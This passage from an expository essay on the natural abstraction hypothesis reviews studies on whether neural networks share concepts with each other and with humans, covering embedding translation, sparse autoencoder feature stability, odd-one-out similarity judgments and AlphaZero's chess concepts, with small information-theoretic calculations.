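A translation between two networks is closer to what the theorems guarantee. Researchers can usually learn one from a list of items that both networks have represented. Finding one without such a list is harder and more informative. If the representations of three texts lie at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from one another in both networks, the distances alone determine which point in one network corresponds to which in the other. If all three distances were equal, the six possible matchings would fit equally well. Translation without a list therefore works only if the two arrangements are similar and irregular enough.

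Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text encoders, networks that turn a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method, vec2vec, first converts each encoder's embeddings into a common intermediate form. Its training data contain no matching pairs. To test it, they translated embeddings from an encoder called Granite into those of another called GTR, and ranked the candidate texts by how close their true GTR embeddings were to the translation:

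| Method | Average cosine similarity | Correct text ranked first | Average rank of correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |
| Optimal transport, a standard way of matching two sets of points | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| Naive baseline | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Optimal transport comes close to vec2vec on this measure but never ranks the correct text first, so high cosine similarity alone is weak evidence of a correct translation. Vec2vec ranked the correct text first 95% of the time when translating from Granite into a third encoder, GTE.

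We can express the first result in bits. The naive baseline's average rank suggests that there were about 8,000 candidates, so identifying one takes 13 bits. By Fano's inequality, someone who can pick the correct text 99% of the time has at most

h(0.01) + 0.01 × 13 ≈ 0.21 bits

of uncertainty left. This is a small conditional entropy, and it comes from a translation that a computer actually found, which the theorems don't guarantee.

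It is less surprising that some translation exists, because if an embedding determines its text, one can recover the text and run it through the other encoder. A good translation therefore doesn't show that either network uses a particular concept, just as Bob's record of the left shoe didn't give him the concept of size.

These encoders are also alike in that they all turn text into embeddings for similar purposes. Dar's follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), approaches the same problem with linear transformations. Translating between images and text without paired examples is harder. Koepke and colleagues say that the successes come from restricted settings, such as image collections with only 100 categories, and don't scale to realistic data.

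### Features that return when the random seed changes

Two networks' whole representations can match even if the networks mix their concepts differently. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find the individual concepts as features, each corresponding to a direction in the network's activity. If a network has one true list of features, two autoencoders trained on it from different random seeds should find the same list.

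Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that they often don't. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and matched the features one to one. A feature counted as shared if its counterpart had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both halves of the autoencoder, the encoder that detects features and the decoder that rebuilds the activity from them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on another model and compared only the decoders:

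| | Language model | Features per autoencoder | Features that recur in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% on average |

All these figures are far above chance. GPT-2's activity has 768 dimensions, and the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.16.

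The studies differ in their models and matching rules, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Size probably explains some of the difference, because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger autoencoders. The type of autoencoder also matters. Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to a change of seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite measurements on GPT-2 in which more than 90% of features were shared. Those autoencoders were smaller and used a different activation function, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable.

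Training more autoencoders doesn't solve the problem quickly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its counterpart in a second run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a network's activity but doesn't provide a complete list of the features the network uses.

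The 75% average for GPT-2 combines many features that returned in nearly every run (stable features) with a smaller group that returned in almost none (unstable features). Gerasimov and colleagues removed features of each kind from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the network's activity. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the network's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. The two groups also differ in content. Automatic descriptions mention substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones.

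Individual unstable features rarely return, but the space they span together is similar from run to run. For example, one run might produce features for a gear's speed and temperature, while another produces two mixtures of them. No feature in the first run matches one in the second, but both pairs contain the same information. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data whose true features they knew.

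For the natural abstraction hypothesis, this is mixed evidence on whether abstractions are discrete. The stable features, which are the most important in the network, behave like members of a discrete set, while the unstable ones behave like arbitrary choices from a continuum of mixtures. But autoencoders favor directions that are rarely active, so the stable features reflect this bias as well as the network's structure. Interpretable features don't settle the question either, since Gerasimov and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders produce plausible-looking features even for transformers with random weights.

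Each of these autoencoders reads only one network, so their agreement doesn't show whether different networks share concepts. Other studies have compared networks. Huh and colleagues cite Dravid and others, who in 2023 found "Rosetta neurons" that respond to the same patterns in a range of image models. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wang and others that identifies corresponding autoencoder features in language models with different architectures. These matches are closer to what the universality hypothesis claims, but shared training data could also produce them.

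### What a direct test would measure

Neighbor scores, translation accuracies and counts of recurring features do not measure mediation or redundancy errors. To calculate those errors, researchers would have to choose two observables and a candidate latent. For example, X1 could be a photograph, X2 its caption, and Λ whether a particular feature of an image model is on or off.

The redundancy errors are fairly easy to estimate. The photograph determines the feature, so H(Λ|X1) is zero. To estimate H(Λ|X2), one can train a classifier to guess the feature from the caption alone. If the feature is on for half the photographs and the classifier is right 95% of the time, H(Λ|X2) is at most h(0.05), or 0.29 bits. By Theorem 1, any exact mediator between photographs and captions would then leave at most 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the feature.

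Mediation is much harder to establish. The error I(X1;X2|Λ) is how much the photograph improves predictions of the caption once the feature is known. An imperfect predictor overestimates the uncertainty about the caption both with and without the photograph, so the difference between the two estimates can be too high or too low. A single feature would also leave most of the shared information unexplained. If photographs and captions share 15 bits, enough to pick out one item among about 33,000, a feature with two values leaves at least 14 of them unexplained. A natural latent would therefore have to combine many features, and the test would have to find the right combination.

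## Comparisons of human and machine concepts

Trained networks may share concepts with one another but not with people. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, they should share concepts with both, because most high-level human concepts are among those that other minds also use (claim 8). Wentworth's argument for this claim starts with how children learn words.

### Learning "apple" from three examples

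A one-megabyte photograph contains 8 million bits. A rule for which photographs show an apple could give a separate yes or no for every possible photograph of that size. A learner with no expectations about the rule would need the answer for each one, and the number of possible photographs has about 2.4 million digits. Toddlers need perhaps one to three examples. In a post that opens with *Background: The Language-Learning Argument*, Wentworth concludes that general experience and built-in expectations rule out nearly all of the possibilities before a child hears the word. The child then only has to attach the word to a category already picked out. Adults and children usually agree on what a word refers to, so they must have picked out roughly the same categories.

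Another post, *Towards a less bullshit model of semantics*, infers from this that a word can't have many possible meanings. That is too strong, because a single example can rule out most candidates. Wentworth himself points out that most scenes contain no apples. Suppose each candidate meaning applies to one scene in a thousand, independently of the others. A wrong candidate then has a one-in-a-billion chance of fitting all three scenes in which a parent says "apple". The child could start with a hundred million candidates and usually be left with only the right one. Real candidates such as "apple" and "fruit" often occur together, so separating them takes more examples. But even a hundred million is a tiny fraction of all possible rules, so something must still exclude most of them before the first example.

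A commenter on the second post suggested that the number of possible meanings could be immense as long as adults and children favor the same ones. If two people from Earth have to find each other somewhere in the galaxy, "the moon" is enough of a clue, although the galaxy is full of moons. A reply accepted the point and restated the claim to say that only the number of meanings with a significant prior probability must be small.

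Some of the preference that adults and children share is built into the brain. One of Wentworth's readers cites an experiment in which fetuses in the last third of pregnancy responded more to patterns arranged like an upright face than to inverted ones, a preference they can't have learned by looking at faces. Communication may also make human concepts more alike. The commenter with the galaxy example thinks people describe the world from a third-person viewpoint largely because such descriptions are easy to share. A mind that never had to talk to anyone might organize everything around its own perceptions.

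Hearing a word can also help to form the concept. Northwestern University's *Infants can use a few labeled examples* describes an experiment in which infants saw six objects of a kind that was new to them. Infants who heard a name for all six learned the category. Those who heard a name for only the first two learned it just as well, which supports Wentworth's premise that a few examples are enough. But infants who heard no names didn't learn the category, so they didn't already have the concept before hearing a word for it. This limits Wentworth's argument but doesn't refute it, because toddlers have far more experience of apples than these infants had of the new objects.

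Wentworth extends the argument to dogs and neural networks, which need more examples than children but far fewer than a learner with no expectations. That standard is too easy to meet, because any network or brain of limited size rules out almost every possible rule before it learns anything. One of his readers calculated that a network with a trillion parameters of 64 bits each can represent at most 2 to the power of 64 trillion different rules. Choosing the network's design therefore excludes all other rules before training begins. Chan and colleagues consider similarities between human minds only weak evidence about minds in general, and expect psychology to be more useful for finding human concepts that are not universal. We need to compare other minds' concepts with ours directly to get evidence about those minds.

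### The odd one out

Psychologists often study concepts by asking people which of three objects is least like the other two. Given a cat, a dog and a teacup, someone who picks the teacup is probably grouping the other two as animals. The THINGS database contains 4.7 million such judgments from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). Its 1,854 objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so people have judged fewer than one in 200 of them. To predict the rest, researchers score each object on a few dozen dimensions, such as how round or food-related it is, choosing the scores that best predict the known judgments.

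Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied this method to VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. For each of 20 million triplets of images, they found the two that produced the most similar activity in the network's second-to-last layer and counted the third as the odd one out. This gave 70 dimensions for the network, compared with 68 for people. They then used each set of dimensions to calculate how similar the objects were to each other. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.55, so each accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. Individual dimensions of the network and of people had correlations of up to 0.80.

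Two raters who didn't know which dimensions came from people then sorted them by content. The human dimensions were mostly about what an object is or what it is used for, while many of the network's were about how it looks. Even dimensions that seemed to match differed. On the animal dimension, the network gave low scores to some images of animals and high scores to cages and mesh. People and the network also often chose the same odd one out for different reasons, much as Alice and Bob predicted the same coin flips with different latents.

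Newer systems have concepts closer to human ones. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million judgments about the same 1,854 objects from language models and from multimodal models, which also process images. From these judgments they derived 66 dimensions that people could interpret and that grouped objects by kind, much as dimensions derived from human judgments do. The dimensions also matched patterns of activity in human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. They conclude that the models' concepts share fundamental features with human ones but are not identical.

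The remaining differences partly reflect what a model has experienced. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested how well concepts derived from the language model LLaMA3-70B predict the human judgments. People disagree about many triplets, so even an ideal predictor would match only about 68% of individual answers, compared with 33% for random guessing. The model's concepts scored below 68% and diverged from people's on dimensions that depend on sight.

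A network can also contain more of the human structure than the similarities between its representations show. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) fitted a linear transformation of networks' representations to one set of human judgments, and the transformed representations then agreed substantially better with two other sets. The study also found that networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects.

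### The dimensions that many networks share

VGG-16's unusual dimensions might be peculiar to that network. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) therefore compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of the THINGS objects. They reduced each model's similarities to 50 dimensions and scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The highest score was 0.54, while repeated analyses of the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions varied considerably between models.

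Online raters then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 dimensions and reported what the photographs had in common. They found no recognizable pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4% of the most shared. For 80% of the most shared dimensions, the photographs had a kind of object or a meaning in common, sometimes along with a similar appearance. Models with more of the shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgments better. As claim 8 predicts, the more widely shared dimensions tend to be the ones people recognize.

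The quirks aren't minor, though, because a dimension's importance to its own model's similarities had almost no correlation (0.01) with how widely other models shared it. Much of each network's organization is therefore not found in other networks or in people. The choice of photographs may also have favored human categories, because the collection contains 12 pictures of each of 1,854 kinds of object that people have names for. When Mahner, Lam and colleagues switched to photographs of objects in cluttered scenes, the models' ranking stayed largely the same, but those objects were familiar too.

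### Typical and less typical members

People also consider some members of a category more typical than others. Most, for example, consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) studied this with 187 everyday Italian categories. When asked for examples of a category, language models tended to give different ones from those that come to mind most readily for people. The study also tested whether the models could recognize the more typical of two examples, such as a glass tumbler rather than a shot glass. They were less accurate for categories with more examples listed by people. A model could therefore apply the word "glass" to the right things and still differ from people on which glasses are typical.

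A language model may not have a single conceptual structure. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), people made 3,600 judgments about which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. A three-dimensional map of the 30 words, based on most of these judgments, predicted 75% of the rest, the same rate at which people agreed with one another. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) summarizes this line of work as showing that human conceptual structure stays consistent across cultures, while that of language models changes with the task. The models in that work are now several generations old. Du and colleagues found stable dimensions in later models, but they used only one task, so their result doesn't show whether the same structure would appear in another.

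### What networks inherit from people

Human training data could explain much of this agreement, just as it could explain agreement between networks. Every network described so far in this section learned from material that people wrote, labeled or photographed, and VGG-16 learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories that people chose.

CLIP, which learns from captioned images, relied more on appearance than people do, but less than the other networks that Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues examined. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found that a network's training data and objective strongly affected how well it agreed with people, while its size and architecture had almost no effect. This could mean that networks copy human categories from their data. But a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis would expect the same result, because varied data also expose a network to more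 of the world.

Some researchers now train models to agree with human judgments. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) trains multimodal models to describe three objects, reason about them using dimensions derived from human behavior, and then choose the odd one out. Agreement with people after such training is not evidence that models arrive at the same concepts independently.

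Other designs remove some of the human influence:

| Design | Human influence removed | Human influence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Vision models that learn without labels or captions | names and categories | people took and selected the photographs |
| Recordings from monkeys' brains | language and labels | people chose the test pictures, and monkeys are our close relatives |
| Recordings from more distant species | most of the shared ancestry | people chose what to look for |
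| Self-play in chess | human games and commentary | people invented the game and its goal |

The 162 vision models included some that learned without labels. Mahner, Lam and colleagues found that differences in training objective did not explain which dimensions were widely shared, so labels are probably not their main source. A network's design alone isn't enough to produce them, because untrained networks scored close to zero. The shared dimensions also helped to predict activity in a high-level visual area of macaques' brains. Macaques have not learned our names for things, although their visual system is a lot like ours.

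For more distant species, the evidence concerns features much simpler than a concept like "apple". Chan and colleagues quote a review that found neurons tuned to lines at a particular angle in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques. However, these neurons form pinwheel patterns in some animals and not in others.

AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, by playing against itself from the rules alone, and still developed concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They searched its internal activity for directions that distinguish the lines of play it prefers from inferior ones. They kept a direction only if the concept could be taught to another network from examples and seemed to be missing from human games. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions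 that illustrated these concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four did better on new positions of the same kind.

Like the earlier example of snow, this is a case of learning a concept once it becomes relevant. It is good evidence that people can learn at least some concepts that a machine discovered on its own, as claim 7 requires. But the study had only four players, and they may have become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves without learning the concept behind them. Schut and colleagues also discarded any concept that a second network couldn't learn, which made success more likely. AlphaZero and the grandmasters share a board, a set of rules and a goal, so the study can't show whether minds with different goals would converge on the same concepts.

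### What the comparisons leave untested

These results mainly bear on claims 5, 8 and 9, which concern the common stock of concepts and its use by people and machines. They support a partial overlap for objects that people can name and photograph, where even Yudkowsky expects some overlap. They provide little evidence on whether these concepts are distinct (claim 6), because the methods that produced the dimensions fit a small number of separate, nonnegative factors and would return such factors even if the underlying concepts blended into one another.

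Like the comparisons between networks, none of these studies measures both mediation and redundancy, so none tests whether a human concept is a natural latent. Mahner, Lam and colleagues came close to measuring redundancy. For each dimension, they calculated the fraction of its variation across photographs that comes from differences between kinds of object. If X1 and X2 are two random photographs of the same kind of object, this fraction is roughly the correlation between the dimension's values for X1 and X2. The fraction was higher for the more widely shared dimensions, so either photograph is a better guide to those. Nobody has made a similar measurement for mediation. Two photographs of apples have much more in common than being food, and we don't know how much of this is explained by a person's concepts, or even by all 50 dimensions together.

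*Towards a less bullshit model of semantics* contains a small calculation of the kind needed to compare human and machine concepts. It uses four measurements of each of about 150 flowers, and the latent is the cluster to which an algorithm assigns a flower. Leaving out any one measurement added between 0.004 and 0.18 bits of uncertainty about the cluster. When the algorithm was run again from a different starting point, the first run's clusters nearly determined the second's. Knowing a flower's first cluster reduced the uncertainty about its second from 1.57 bits to about 0.22. But this compares two runs of the same algorithm, using measurements that people chose.

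The post gives only a sketch for a human word like "teacup". A cup has nearly the same shape at every moment, so its shape should be a natural latent over those moments, and "teacup" would refer to a cluster of similar shapes. The post doesn't specify which features of a shape to compare, so researchers would have to decide that to test the idea. They could then calculate the errors for the cluster and check whether it contains the things people call teacups.
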